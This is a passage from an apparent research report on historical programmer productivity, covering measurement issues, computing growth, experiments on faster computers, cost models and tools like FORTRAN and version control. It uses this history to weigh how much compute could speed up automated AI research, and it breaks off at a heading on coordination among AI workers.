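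Neither lines nor function points fully reflect quality. Two programs with the same functions get the same function point count even if one is slow, insecure and hard to use. Some evidence suggests that quality rose. In QSM's data, the median time between defects during a new system's first month of use increased from 3.5 days in the 1980s to 5.4 days in the latest decade. Extra testing takes labor, so a team that delivers more reliable software can appear less productive. Reifer estimates that, for a telecommunications program, allowing 3 to 10 defects per thousand lines at release instead of 1 to 3 raises measured productivity by 18 to 40%.

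Counting rules can change measured productivity as much as a decade of progress does. According to Reifer, including comments and blank lines increases a program's measured size by 20 to 40%, depending on the language. Leaving out the work before detailed design makes productivity look 40 to 60% higher. These choices would not affect the growth rate if everyone made them the same way every year, but Reifer's records for 2000 used different categories from those for 2010 and needed adjustment before comparison. Few of the same projects appear in both sets.

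Project size also affects the averages. QSM finds that larger projects are more productive on every measure it has tried, including lines and function points per month. The median amount of new and changed code per project has fallen by 75% since the 1980s, so average productivity could fall even if teams became more productive at every project size. QSM also suggests that its data may contain more enhancement and maintenance projects than before, which tend to have lower productivity.

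Reifer, however, attributes slow progress partly to software becoming bigger and more complex. This is compatible with the shrinking projects in QSM's data, because a small project can add to a large existing system. Hatton, Spinellis and van Genuchten (2016), in *The Long-Term Growth Rate of Evolving Software*, examined 404 million lines of code and found that systems typically double in size every 42 months, or grow by about 21% a year. This growth rate does not measure output per programmer, because a system can grow when more people work on it. It does show that programmers increasingly work on large bodies of existing code, which they must understand before they can change it safely.

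The organizations that contribute data are not typical either. QSM's clients pay to measure and estimate their projects, and QSM accepts only about 40% of the projects they submit. Java was the most common main language among projects finished after 2010, with Cobol a distant second, which suggests that established corporate systems make up a large part of the sample. Failed projects are largely missing. QSM's *Analysis Function Point Trends* explains that records of these projects are incomplete at best, and that the people involved would often rather hide what happened. A database of completed projects therefore cannot show whether failure became more or less common over the decades.

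Companies that contributed records to Reifer received industry benchmarks in exchange, on condition that Reifer keep the details secret, so outsiders cannot check the calculations. Reifer compared the results with two other databases and found them reasonable after adjusting for differences in scope. This comparison gives some support for the level of productivity in 2010, but it does not verify the growth since 2000.

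National statistics avoid the problem of volunteers, but sales are a poor measure of how much programming was done. A company can sell a finished program to twice as many customers without doing twice as much programming, so real sales per developer rise because the market has grown. The industries Fleming covers also include data processing and hosting, where part of the revenue pays for running computers. Both effects could make programmers look more productive than they are.

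### How official prices treat custom software

The price index is another problem, especially for software that a company writes for itself or orders from a contractor. Statisticians can track the price of a packaged program from year to year, but a custom program is made only once, so it has no earlier price for comparison. In-house software has no market price.

Until 2003, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) used the cost of programmers' pay and other inputs as the price of custom and in-house software, according to *BEA Deflators for Information and Communications Technology Goods and Services* (Strassner and Wasshausen, 2021). This method assumed that programmers' productivity never changed. If those costs rose by 3%, the price index rose by 3% too, even if programmers had become faster.

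In 2003, the Bureau began to include the price of packaged software, giving it a weight of 25% and input costs 75%. In 2018, it added an explicit allowance for productivity, which lowers the growth of the input-cost part by about 1.5 percentage points a year for 1997–2006 and 0.8 points from 2007. The Bureau based these figures partly on productivity growth across US business and partly on its own research into software projects. Strassner and Wasshausen describe the adjustment as imprecise and conservative.

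So the official index does assume slow productivity growth. Suppose input costs rise by 2% a year, and the price of packaged software falls by 3.6%, its average rate from 2007 to 2017. With the weights from 2003, the index for custom software stays exactly flat:

0.75 × (2% − 0.8%) + 0.25 × (−3.6%) = 0

If a company's spending per programmer rises by 2%, the statistics will show real output per programmer rising by 2%, even if the programmers wrote twice as much software or none at all.

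The choice of method affects the results. The 2018 revision changed the average movement of the custom and in-house price indexes over 1997–2017 from a rise of 1.0% a year to a fall of 0.1%. That added about a percentage point a year to the growth of real output without any new information about what most programmers produced. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Price Index for Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* puts the price of custom software in 2024 only 19% below its 1985 level, an average fall of about half a percent a year.

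Fleming argues that software prices fell much faster than the official index for all software, which fell by 1.6% a year from 2002 to 2022. Fleming cites research by the economists David Byrne and Carol Corrado, who found annual falls of 5.5% for 1994–2004, 3.5% for 2004–2008 and 4.1% for 2008–2014. For 2015–2020, Fleming estimates that prices fell by 7.6% a year, 6.5 percentage points faster than the official figure for those years.

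That estimate allows for the cheap cloud services and free open-source software that companies now use alongside programmers. It also assumes that programmers in ordinary companies became more productive at the same rate as those in the software industry. The price estimate therefore already uses Fleming's productivity figure, so adding the 6.5 points to the 3.1% growth in output per developer would be circular. The correction should not simply be added to Bessen's 3.9% either, because Bessen describes the price declines found by Fleming and by Byrne and Corrado as comparable to those in the Boston University data.

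Much larger errors are conceivable. The Bureau experimented with a database that recorded prices and function points for more than 8,000 software projects from 2006 to 2013. In the preliminary results, quality-adjusted prices fell by 10 to 25% a year, while the published index rose by about 1%. The Bureau tested dozens of statistical models but found the resulting indexes too volatile to use.

If those price falls reflected programmers' productivity, output per programmer would have been growing by more than 10% a year. The Bureau's other findings make such fast growth unlikely. Its project data also included hours worked, and from 2007 they showed productivity growing only slightly faster than in US business as a whole. Jones's and Reifer's estimates for the 2000s are also far below 10%. Official statistics probably understate the growth in programmers' output, but by a few percentage points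 a year at most.

### The growth of computing

Computing power grew far faster than output per programmer. In *Spending Moore's Dividend*, a Microsoft Research report, Larus (2008) puts the growth of processor performance at 40 to 50% a year over three decades, which compounds to an increase of about 24,000-fold to 190,000-fold over thirty years. Between Intel's 8080 processor of 1974 and its Core 2 Duo of 2006, the number of transistors rose from 4,500 to 291 million, and clock speed rose from 2 million to 2.93 billion cycles per second.

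These rates are approximate, since no single test works on machines from both ends of the period. Larus links several generations of a standard set of test programs to compare an Intel processor from 1985 with the Core 2 Duo, and finds the newer one 661 times as fast. That is about 36% a year over 21 years, somewhat below the headline rate. The difference doesn't change the general picture, because even 36% a year would multiply performance about 10,000-fold in thirty years.

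Around 2004, limits on power and heat ended the rapid growth in the speed of a single processor. Manufacturers began putting several processors, or cores, on each chip. A chip with eight cores can run eight separate tasks at once, but won't finish one task eight times as fast unless a programmer can divide the task into parts. Larus expected the speed of a single core to improve by 10 to 15% a year at best.

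Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, continue the story by combining test scores with the prices of processors. This is the source of the earlier estimate that computation became about a hundred times cheaper between 2000 and 2022. Most of the fall came early. Averaged across their tests, the cost of computation fell by about 36% a year from 2000 to 2005, 19% a year from 2005 to 2015, and only 3% a year from 2015 to 2022. (Their tables give these rates as base-10 logarithms, so the published numbers look smaller.)

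The hundredfold figure is an average of two different results. Performance per dollar improved by a factor of roughly 400 to 500 for computers working through many tasks at once, but only about 15 to 20 for the speed of finishing a single task. Extra cores let a programmer run many independent tests at the same time, but they help much less when the programmer is waiting for one long step to finish. The benchmark scores come mainly from powerful servers and may not represent the desktop machines on which many programmers worked.

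Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that AI research relies on, kept improving faster. Coyle and Hampton find that the cost of computing on GPUs fell by about 28% a year from 2006 to 2015 and 17% a year from 2015 to 2022. GPUs perform many similar calculations at once, which suits graphics and neural networks but not most of the steps in ordinary programming.

Much of the extra computing went to users. Larus says it was used for richer displays, new features, security checks and layers of software that make programs easier to build. A spelling checker that runs while someone types would have been impractical on an early personal computer. The number of lines of code in Windows grew more slowly than processor performance after the mid-1990s, but its recommended processor and memory roughly kept pace with the number of transistors on a chip. The same amount of code therefore needed far more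 computing.

Some of this computing replaced programmers' effort. In the 1970s, Bill Gates shortened a message in a version of the BASIC language from "READY" to "OK" to save a few bytes of memory. Larus remarks that no developer would now consider doing this, and that nobody could build today's large systems that carefully. But Larus could not determine how much computing went to each purpose, because no one had measured it systematically. There is no good estimate of how much labor programmers saved because computing on users' machines was cheap.

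### Comparing the two histories

Longstreet's estimate of 4% annual growth implies that output per programmer grew about threefold over the three decades to 2000. Processor performance grew at least 10,000-fold over a similar period. No plausible error in the productivity figures could explain this gap. For output per programmer to have matched computing's growth of 40% a year, Longstreet's estimate would have to be 36 percentage points too low every year for thirty years.

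The gap since then is smaller. From 2003 to 2022, output per developer roughly doubled, according to Bessen's figure, while computation became about 24 times cheaper on Coyle and Hampton's average rates. If companies had kept their real spending on computing per developer constant, each developer would have had about 24 times as much computation. Output per developer would have needed to grow by about 18% a year to match that increase. Only the Bureau of Economic Analysis's abandoned price indexes imply growth that fast.

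Fleming finds that from 2010 to 2015, when the cost of computation was still falling 19% a year, the industries' output grew no faster than their number of developers. After 2015, the fall in computing costs slowed to 3% a year, but output per developer began to rise again. The timing suggests that other factors determined how much programmers produced in those years. It does not show that cheaper computing was useless, because Fleming links the earlier stagnation to a burst of hiring after the recession. Coyle and Hampton take a similar view of the wider economy, calling computing power "in no way the binding constraint" on productivity and pointing instead to skills and organization.

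Even the modest growth in programmers' output cannot all be due to faster computers. Programmers also gained better languages, more reusable code and new ways of organizing their work, some of which would have helped on older machines. But customers also demanded more complex and reliable software, which held measured output down. The long-run totals combine all these influences, so they do not isolate the effect of more computing.

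## Experiments and cost models on programmers' access to computers

An experiment can isolate the effect of faster computers by giving programmers a better machine and measuring how much sooner they finish. The System Development Corporation, a US defense contractor, did this in the 1960s, IBM did it around 1980, and Google has done it more recently. Cost models, which companies use to estimate how much labor a project will need, provide further evidence because some raise the estimate when the machine is slow or small.

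### Batch processing and time-sharing

In the early 1960s, most programmers used computers through batch processing. A programmer handed in a program, operators ran it along with other people's jobs, and the results came back hours later. A single typing error could mean the programmer had waited for nothing. Time-sharing let many people use a computer at once, each typing at a terminal. The computer switched between their programs every fraction of a second, so each person seemed to have the machine to themselves.

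Time-sharing needed extra equipment, and constantly switching between users took up computing power. Supporters argued that it saved enough of programmers' time to be worth the cost, while critics expected programmers to become careless once they no longer had to wait. In *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programing Performance*, Sackman, Erikson and Grant (1966) reported what they believed were the first controlled experiments comparing time-sharing with offline programming.

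Twelve programmers, with an average of seven years' experience, each wrote two programs at their desks. The Algebra program solved equations that a user typed in, and the Maze program found the only path through a maze. Each programmer then debugged one program using time-sharing and the other under simulated batch processing, in which a staff member ran the program and the results took two hours. In a second experiment, nine trainees worked on two easier problems. For one, they had to leave the system after every run and wait for a free terminal, usually for some minutes.

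| Problem | Programmers | Average hours with delays | Average hours without delays | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | Experienced | 50.2 | 34.5 | 1.5 |
| Maze | Experienced | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Sorting numbers | Trainees | 4.7 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Cube puzzle | Trainees | 13.6 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

The experienced programmers' hours include time spent waiting. The 8.3-hour gap on the Maze program equals about four two-hour waits, so a programmer with other useful work to do would have lost much less time. *Programmer Variability* (Dickey, 1981) reanalyzed the results for the eight programmers who already knew the experiment's main language. Time-sharing made them 2.53 times as fast, mainly because it removed the two-hour wait. The trainees gained more than their waiting time alone would explain. Sackman and colleagues suggest that programmers with constant access don't have to "warm up" and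 remember the problem again after each interruption.

The experienced programmers appear to have saved labor by using more computing. On the Algebra program, time-sharing used 40% more processor time and 31% less of the programmers' time. The computer scientist Butler Lampson, in *A Critique of "An Exploratory Investigation of Programmer Performance"*, put the price of a comparable machine at $350 an hour and a programmer's time at $10 or more. At those prices, time-sharing cost about $35 more in computing per program and saved $157 in labor. But the difference in processor time was not statistically significant, and the trainees used less processor time when they had constant access. The experiments therefore do not establish how much computing it took to save an hour of labor.

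Lampson also thought the time-sharing system was a poor one. To change one line, a programmer had to retranslate the whole program, which took 10 to 15 minutes at the terminal. On better systems the same change took about 10 seconds. The benefit of good interactive computing may therefore have been larger than the experiment indicated. Sackman and colleagues also tried only one length of batch delay, so their results cannot show how the benefit changes as the wait gets shorter.

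### Differences between programmers

The experiment became famous instead for the 28:1 ratio between the slowest programmer, who took 170 hours to debug the Algebra program, and the fastest, who took 6. Dickey points out that the slowest used batch processing and machine language, while the fastest had time-sharing and a higher-level language. After allowing for such differences, Dickey attributes only a 5:1 range to the programmers themselves. Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, gets 14:1 by comparing only people who worked under the same conditions, and 9.5:1 after also leaving out those who used machine language. Derek Jones, who writes the software research blog *The Shape of Code*, likewise attributes much of the 28:1 ratio to the techniques people used.

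Even after correction, the differences between programmers are large enough to make the effect of time-sharing uncertain. Debugging times for the six people who worked on the Algebra program with delays had a standard deviation of 58.9 hours, so their average has a standard error of about 24 hours, which is more than the 15.7 hours that time-sharing appeared to save. The experienced programmers' advantage with time-sharing became statistically significant only after Sackman and colleagues transformed the data and adjusted for how quickly each person wrote code.

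Prechelt also assembled data from 61 experiments or parts of experiments. Typically, a programmer in the slower half of a group took about twice as long as one in the faster half. Derek Jones writes that experiments usually find the largest differences between people, smaller ones from practice, and the smallest from the tool or technique under study. A dozen people are enough to show that a two-hour delay substantially lowers productivity, but not to measure the loss precisely.

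### Waiting for seconds

Once programmers worked at terminals, they often waited seconds instead of hours for the computer. Designers had considered a two-second wait acceptable because they thought people used the pause to plan their next step. Doherty and Thadhani disputed this in an IBM brochure from the early 1980s. They counted transactions, a transaction being a user's command and the computer's reply. A programmer completed about 180 transactions an hour (one every 20 seconds) when the reply took 3 seconds, and 371 (one every 9.7 seconds) when it took 0.3 seconds.

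Faster replies account directly for only 2.7 of the 10.3 seconds saved. The rest came from the programmers, who took 17 seconds to enter the next command after a slow reply but 9.4 seconds after a fast one. Doherty attributes this to delays making people lose the short sequence of planned actions they keep in mind. However, a transaction is not a unit of finished software, and programmers who get instant replies might use more commands to do the same work.

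IBM's laboratory in Portsmouth, England, measured finished software instead. It gave each programmer on one project a terminal with a fast connection, which cut response time from 2.3 seconds to 0.84. The team needed 18.7 months of programmers' time, 39% less than IBM had estimated. It produced 14.4 function points per programmer per month, 58% more than on a similar project six months earlier, and testers reported fewer than half as many problems per function point.

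This was one team on one project. The programmers had their own terminals as well as faster responses, and they may have learned from the earlier project. IBM also had a commercial interest, because it sold the larger processors that fast response required. The brochure recommends buying them, and every case in it supports the purchase. Delays of a few seconds probably did slow programmers down, but 58% is likely too high an estimate of the effect of response time alone.

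### Build delays at Google

Programmers still wait for automated tests and for builds, in which a computer turns their code into a program that can run. *Developer Productivity for Humans, Part 4* (Jaspan and Green, 2023) examined how Google's developers react to slow builds. *Build times and developer productivity*, a newsletter from DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' work, describes a blind experiment from that research. Google gave 15% of its developers faster build machines, which shortened the median developer's builds by a few seconds.

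Developers' behavior did not change for two months. In the third month, those with the faster machines ran one more build a week and submitted 24 more lines of code than the others. They completed small and medium changes with 11% less active work and 14% less elapsed time, and the improvement lasted through two more months of observation. These effects are surprisingly large given that each build was only a few seconds faster. The researchers tracked many outcomes, and DX mentions no improvement for large changes, so the percentages may not apply to developers' work as a whole. Still, the result suggests that faster machines could help programmers who already had good ones.

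Jaspan and Green found no build time below which developers stayed on task, though they had expected one. Any reduction helped, although longer builds needed proportionally larger cuts. Developers chose what to do during a build based on how long they expected it to take, and they often guessed wrong, so more predictable builds could help even if they were no faster. Scacchi (1995), in *Understanding Software Productivity*, reports that Conte and colleagues had similarly found that keeping response times consistent mattered more than reducing the average.

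A larger Google study suggests that the gains from faster builds are small. *What Improves Developer Productivity at Google?* (Cheng, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2022) compared two surveys of 2,139 engineers, taken nine months apart, with records of their builds and tests. Engineers whose slower builds had become even slower by the second period rated themselves slightly less productive. By this estimate, halving build time would raise self-rated productivity by less than 2%. Changes in test time had no detectable effect, while satisfaction with code quality mattered much more.

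The method may understate the effect of build times. Cheng and colleagues included engineers' complaints about the build and test cycle as a separate factor, which could absorb part of that effect. Self-ratings on a five-point scale are also a coarse measure of output. Even so, the error would have to be large for build times to matter as much as the two-hour delays of the 1960s.

### Penalties for scarce computing in COCOMO

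Experiments on debugging or typing commands cover only part of a programmer's job. Cost models estimate the effect on a whole project. The software engineer Barry Boehm published one of the best known, the Constructive Cost Model or COCOMO, in 1981. It starts from the size of the program and multiplies the estimated effort by a factor for each condition that makes the work easier or harder:

Effort = A × (size)^B × (product of the multipliers)

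The constants A and B convert size into months of labor, and a multiplier of 1 represents normal conditions. The 1981 multiplier for turnaround ranges from 0.87 for interactive computing to 1.15 for waits of more than 12 hours. A project that would normally take 100 months of labor takes 115 with the longest waits and 87 with interactive computing. Since the program is the same, moving from the longest waits to interactive computing raises output per person by a factor of 1.15/0.87, or about 32%.

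That is much less than the 2.5-fold gain in Dickey's reanalysis, but debugging is only part of a project. If debugging took 40% of programmers' time and became 2.5 times as fast, and other work did not change, output per person would rise by about 32%. The 40% is only an illustration, so the exact match is a coincidence. Still, a dramatic result in a short experiment can be consistent with a modest gain on a full project.

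Two other multipliers apply when the finished program uses most of its machine's processor time or memory, because programmers then have to spend extra effort making it fit.

| Share of the machine's capacity the program uses | Multiplier for processor time | Multiplier for memory |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 1.11 | 1.06 |
| 85% | 1.30 | 1.21 |
| 95% | 1.66 | 1.56 |

The first increases in processor speed raise output the most. If a program uses 95% of the available processor time, a processor 12% faster lowers that to 85% and raises output per person by 28%. Going from 70% to 50% takes a processor 40% faster but raises output by only 11%. Below 50%, more speed brings no further gain. Removing the worst shortages of both processor time and memory would raise output 2.6-fold. That figure is a rough guide to the labor programmers saved when they no longer had to fit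 programs into small machines, one of the savings that Larus could not measure. It excludes any savings from using more convenient but less efficient languages.

In *Cost Models for Future Software Life Cycle Processes*, Boehm, Clark and colleagues (1995) removed the turnaround multiplier from a new version of COCOMO because most developers had interactive workstations by then and the multiplier had "lost most of its significance". They kept the multipliers for processor time and memory because many programs grow to use whatever capacity is available, so computing can become scarce again when customers ask for more demanding software. The ability of analysts and programmers mattered more than any of these shortages, with a combined range of about fourfold.

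COCOMO's multipliers depend heavily on expert judgment, unlike the hours measured in an experiment, because Boehm had records of only 63 projects, too few to estimate each of the 15 multipliers reliably. Boehm and colleagues left the processor and memory multipliers unchanged in 1995 because they had no strong evidence for changing them. The point at which extra capacity stops helping is therefore partly an assumption of the model.

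Records from real projects give the multipliers some support. Scacchi describes a study of 44 projects at the telecommunications company ITT. Productivity was lower when the software had tight limits on timing or memory and higher when programmers had larger computers. Lawrence's study of 278 Australian business programs, which Scacchi also surveys, found that productivity rose with faster turnaround but fell when programmers tested their code online. The finding on online testing conflicts with the 1960s experiments. Organizations may have used online testing for harder programs, or it may have encouraged the carelessness that critics of time-sharing had predicted.

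### Why the gains level off

Simple arithmetic explains much of the pattern. Suppose a programmer repeatedly works for h seconds and then waits w seconds for the computer. Output is proportional to 1/(h + w), so making the computer 1% faster raises output by about w/(h + w) percent. This fraction, the share of time spent waiting, is the output elasticity of computing. Eliminating the wait multiplies output by (h + w)/h, which is the largest gain a faster computer can give while h stays the same.

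In IBM's data, waiting took up 15% of the cycle when replies took 3 seconds and only 3% when they took 0.3 seconds. With 0.3-second replies, even an infinitely fast computer would have raised the pace by only about 3% more, unless the programmers also kept speeding up. This is equivalent to a CES function with ρ = −1, where K is the speed of the computer and L is the speed of the programmer. The model is only approximate, because programmers lose more time than the delay itself if it breaks their concentration, and less if they do something useful while they wait.

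Multiplying the largest effects together gives a generous estimate of the total gain. Time-sharing made debugging 2.5 times as fast, quick computer responses doubled the number of transactions, and machines with spare capacity reduced programming effort by a factor of 2.6. The product is about 13, whereas processor performance grew at least 10,000-fold over thirty years. The estimate is generous because two of the three figures cover only part of a programmer's work.

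The estimate leaves out ways of working that programmers develop only after computing has been cheap for years. None of the experiments lasted long enough for these to appear, and even a small adjustment at Google took two months. The experiments therefore measure a short-run response, and Davidson's argument that long-run elasticities tend to be higher applies to them too.

In most of these comparisons, the same people got a better machine, whereas automated AI research would add labor to a fixed stock of compute. The closest parallel is a case in Doherty and Thadhani's brochure. In 1979, the US National Institutes of Health had a computer designed for 300 simultaneous users of programming, word processing and other services. As the number approached 400, the average response time rose to 4 seconds and a typical session lengthened from 32 minutes to 48. Users spent an extra 22,500 hours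 a month at their terminals but completed the same number of tasks.

The delays caused some of the crowding, because people who take longer to finish occupy terminals for longer. Waiting for replies explains at most 6 of the 16 extra minutes, since a session had about 90 transactions. The rest must have come from slower users or from the batch jobs they submitted. Doherty and Thadhani put the cost of the extra time at $900,000 a month, 15 times the added cost of a processor fast enough to remove the delays. A company with a fixed stock of hardware could not buy a faster processor, and would have to get each result with less computing.

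## What better languages and tools did for programmers

In most of the experiments on faster computers, programmers kept the same languages and tools, but over the decades programmers also got better ones. Many of these needed the extra computing power, so their benefits are hard to separate from those of faster machines. The evidence comes mostly from companies' own records and programmers' recollections.

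### FORTRAN and the first compilers

Before there were compilers to translate code into machine instructions, programmers wrote those instructions almost one by one. Some early "automatic programming" systems made this easier, but John Backus recalls in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981) that they slowed the computer by a factor of five or ten. Backus led the IBM team that created FORTRAN, a language resembling algebra, and its compiler.

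The slowdown mattered because machine time was expensive. IBM (1954) estimated in its preliminary report on FORTRAN that running the finished program took about 25 cents of every dollar spent solving a problem by computer. The rest went to planning the program (under 25 cents), people's time for coding and debugging (over 25 cents) and machine time for debugging (about 25 cents). If the finished program took five times as long to run, the cost of running it would rise from 25 cents to $1.25, more than the whole job had cost before. IBM promised that FORTRAN programs would run about as fast as handwritten ones and that the system would "virtually eliminate coding and debugging", cutting the total cost by more than half.

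By the time FORTRAN was finished, its designers described a less extreme goal of reducing coding and debugging to under a fifth of the previous work. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) describes a programmer who took a one-day course and then wrote a program in four hours. The programmer guessed that coding it by hand might have taken three days. Backus and colleagues warn that a single case is seldom a good measure of a system, particularly when its designers choose the case.

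Records from users are better evidence. George Ryckman supervised computer operations at General Motors' research laboratories when FORTRAN arrived. His *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks* reports that studies there found FORTRAN cut programming and coding effort by a factor of 5 to 10, not counting the time spent formulating the problem. The cost of a typical assignment, including people and machine time, fell by a factor of only 2.5.

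Backus's *Automatic Programming* (1958) reports a similar result from the Service Bureau Corporation, an IBM subsidiary that wrote programs for customers. According to its records, each debugged instruction cost about a quarter as much with FORTRAN. Programming and debugging had made up between half and three-quarters of the cost of solving a problem, so the total cost would have fallen by a factor of 1.6 to 2.3. That is close to the factor of more than 2 that IBM had promised, although FORTRAN had not eliminated coding and debugging.

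Neither company gave the same job to two matched groups of programmers, so differences between jobs could have affected the results. At General Motors, direct comparison soon became impossible because people began writing larger and more complex programs. FORTRAN also let engineers write programs they would previously have handed to the laboratory's 15 to 20 full-time programmers. This increased the amount of programming without necessarily raising output per programmer.

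### Code generators and fourth-generation languages

Later tools were meant to bring another jump of this kind. With a code generator or a "fourth-generation language", a user describes a report or data-entry screen, and the software produces the detailed instructions. The first three generations were machine code, assembly language and languages such as FORTRAN.

The evidence for a second jump is weak. Scacchi describes Allan Albrecht's study of 24 business projects at IBM from 1974 to 1978. Function points per unit of effort tripled, and programmers who used a specialized database language were more productive than those who used general-purpose PL/I or COBOL. But the teams also adopted new design methods during those years. Albrecht, who invented function points, managed the department, told its supervisors to collect the data, and did not explain how the weights in the function-point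 formula were chosen. Scacchi therefore doubts that the new languages caused the gain. In QSM's much larger database, language has little measurable effect on productivity.

Code generators worked well for some narrow jobs, such as sorting data. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) explains that a few parameters describe these problems fully, and that programmers already know many ways to solve them and clear rules for choosing between those ways. Most software has none of these advantages. Brooks was more impressed by spreadsheets and simple database programs, which let office workers do jobs that would once have needed a custom program. Since those workers are not programmers, statistics on output per programmer exclude most of this gain.

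### Brooks's calculation

Brooks's essay is about how much any tool could achieve. It divides the difficulties of programming into essential and accidental ones. Essential difficulties come from working out what the software must do and how its parts fit together. Accidental difficulties come from expressing that design in a particular language and getting it to run on a particular machine. "Accidental" here means incidental. For example, the hours a 1960s programmer spent waiting for batch results were an accidental difficulty.

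Suppose a tool completely removes a part of the work that takes up a share s of the total time. The remaining work takes 1 − s of the original time, so the speedup is:

maximum speedup = 1/(1 − s)

Removing half of the work doubles the speed, removing three-quarters quadruples it, and removing 90% increases it tenfold. If a tool only makes a fraction s of the work k times as fast, the overall speedup is 1/(1 − s + s/k). For example, if coding had been 70% of the cost of a job at General Motors and FORTRAN had cut the cost of coding to a seventh, the total cost would have fallen by a factor of 2.5, which is the reduction Ryckman reports.

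The same arithmetic limited the benefit of faster replies from the computer, with s as the share of time spent waiting. Brooks thought that even if a programmer's machine were ten times faster, thinking would still be the main activity of the day.

How much a tool can speed up a project depends on which work it can remove. Brooks's rule of thumb in *The Mythical Man-Month* gives a third of the schedule to design, a sixth to coding and half to testing. By that rule, eliminating coding alone would make a project only 1.2 times as fast, which is also the limit for an AI assistant that helps only with coding. Eliminating both coding and testing would make the project three times as fast.

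In 1986, Brooks believed that essential work already took most of programmers' time. If so, removing every accidental difficulty would less than double their productivity. His essay from that year, "No Silver Bullet", contains no measurements of how programmers spent their time. In 1995 he put accidental work at "about half or less of the total", but called this an opinion and said measurement could in principle settle the question.

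Brooks argued that no single development would bring a tenfold gain within a decade, but he expected sustained work on many improvements to bring one eventually. Some of these improvements would also reduce essential work. For instance, a company that buys a finished payroll program avoids designing one.

The calculation also assumes that people keep doing the essential thinking at the same speed. Brooks doubted that AI would change this, but most AI in 1986 applied rules collected from human experts. An AI system that could design software would speed up that thinking too. If AI did all the thinking in AI research, the time experiments take to run would be the only part that nobody could remove without more hardware.

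### Luu's reply

In *Against essential and accidental complexity* (2020), the programmer Dan Luu objects that nobody can estimate the accidental share from the jobs people currently do, because they don't attempt jobs that their tools make hopelessly slow. Luu once analyzed data on how a company's software used its computers. Each query took a few minutes but used about a year of processor time. Luu calculates that this would have needed about ten Cray-2 supercomputers in 1986, and the manufacturer apparently built only 27 of them. Luu estimates that essential difficulties made up less than 1% of the work that remained even with modern tools.

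Cheap computing ran the queries. It also made Luu's tools possible, because their developers did not have to make them run efficiently on a slow machine. The short experiments on faster computers could not detect this second benefit.

Luu's best-documented example is Windows 2000. Version control software records each change to a project's code and combines changes from different people. Modern systems let a team work on a separate "branch" and merge it into the main code later. Microsoft's system had no branches, so teams copied the entire source code and merged the copies by hand. The project had 1,400 developers but could accept only about 100 changes on a good day, or one per developer every 14 days. Luu thinks better version control, better testing and faster machines could have sped up this work at least tenfold.

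When Microsoft replaced the system, the time a developer needed to update a machine with other people's changes fell from two hours a day to five minutes, according to *Windows A Software Engineering Odyssey* by Mark Lucovsky, one of the project's senior engineers. In an eight-hour day, this would leave about a third more time for other work, assuming developers could do nothing useful during the update. That is a large gain from one tool, but far less than tenfold. The estimate excludes any benefit from merging changes sooner.

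Merging became much faster in the long run. Microsoft (2017) reports that about 3,500 Windows engineers using the version control system Git made 2,500 pull requests, or proposed changes, each working day. That is ten times the rate per engineer on Windows 2000, which had 100 changes a day. The figures do not show that each engineer produced ten times as much software, because engineers may submit smaller changes when submitting is easy, and many of the pull requests were probably for a team's own branch.

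Claims about automated testing, in which a computer checks the program after each change, are larger, but there are fewer measurements. Luu says that keeping a large project's code always working should easily double productivity compared with building it once a week. Luu considers the speedup infinite for some systems, because most teams using 1980s methods would never have finished them. This is plausible for software such as a large distributed database, but it compares a finished product with a hypothetical failure.

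Neither Brooks nor Luu measured how programmers divide their time between essential and accidental work. Brooks generalized from his experience with large projects, while Luu chose tasks from a job that involved a lot of data analysis. Luu also argues that the boundary is unclear. Brooks counts buying a component as a way to reduce essential work, but the same component may come free with a programming language, and Brooks says languages reduce accidental work.

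### Small gains over decades

In *Giving more tools to software engineers*, Erik Bernhardsson (2020) accepts that no single tool made a dramatic difference, but argues that together they made programmers "orders of magnitude more productive" over two decades. He once spent a week adding credit card payments to a web shop, a job that took 15 minutes by 2020. Many of his colleagues had spent 20–30% of their time reconciling their changes with other people's under an early Git workflow. Eliminating that work would make them 1.25 to 1.4 times as productive.

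If ten successive tools each removed a fifth of the remaining work, programmers would become about nine times as fast. Together the tools would have removed 89% of the original work, so Brooks's limit still applies. Compounding can produce a tenfold gain only if tools can eventually remove 90% of the work, and Brooks and Luu disagree about whether they can.

The national figures do not show gains as large as Bernhardsson describes. A tenfold increase in twenty years requires about 12% growth a year, three times the rate Bessen found for US developers from 2003 to 2022. Bernhardsson's examples could still be accurate. Adding payments became about 160 times as fast, but once a job takes 15 minutes, programmers spend nearly all their time on other work. Bernhardsson also expects cheaper software to create demand for programs that weren't worth writing before. If those programs are harder to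 write or less valuable, measured productivity will grow more slowly than the speed of any particular task.

### Brooks's law and the penalty for working in parallel

Better tools make each programmer faster. A company can also try to finish sooner by hiring more programmers, but Brooks's law holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The existing team has to redivide the work and train the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to communicate with.

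Suppose six programmers have one month of work left, and their manager adds six more. Each newcomer spends a month learning the project and takes up half of an experienced colleague's time. The team completes only half of the remaining work in that month and needs another week to finish. If the project had had four months left, the same newcomers would have cut that to 2.75 months. Training alone therefore delays a project only when little time remains, but a larger team spends extra time on communication for as long as it stays larger.

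In Microsoft's *It's on the whiteboard* (2005), an engineer says that nightly Windows builds worked with about 20 people but often failed for days at a time with a couple of hundred. Lucovsky estimates that errors in the shared code took 20 minutes a day to fix with 200 developers and 10.2 hours a day with 1,400, about a 30-fold increase for a team seven times as large. He appears to have calculated these times from rules of thumb about how often developers make mistakes. Microsoft responded by giving each team its own branch, so that one team's error no longer stopped everyone else.

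Growth models represent a related penalty with the exponent λ. At Davidson and Houlden's central value of 0.6, doubling research effort raises the pace of progress by 52%. Models of programming effort imply a smaller penalty through their exponent on program size, which Brooks reports as 1.05 to 1.2 from Boehm's data and about 1.5 from some other studies. On the same schedule, doubling the labor yields 78–94% more software with Boehm's values and 59% more with an exponent of 1.5.

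The two penalties differ. Economists use λ mainly to account for duplicated discoveries, while the cost models measure how much harder large programs are to write, though QSM finds that larger projects are more productive. Under Brooks's law, extra labor can also be harmful, which is impossible in the growth models as long as λ is above zero.

### Coordination among AI workers

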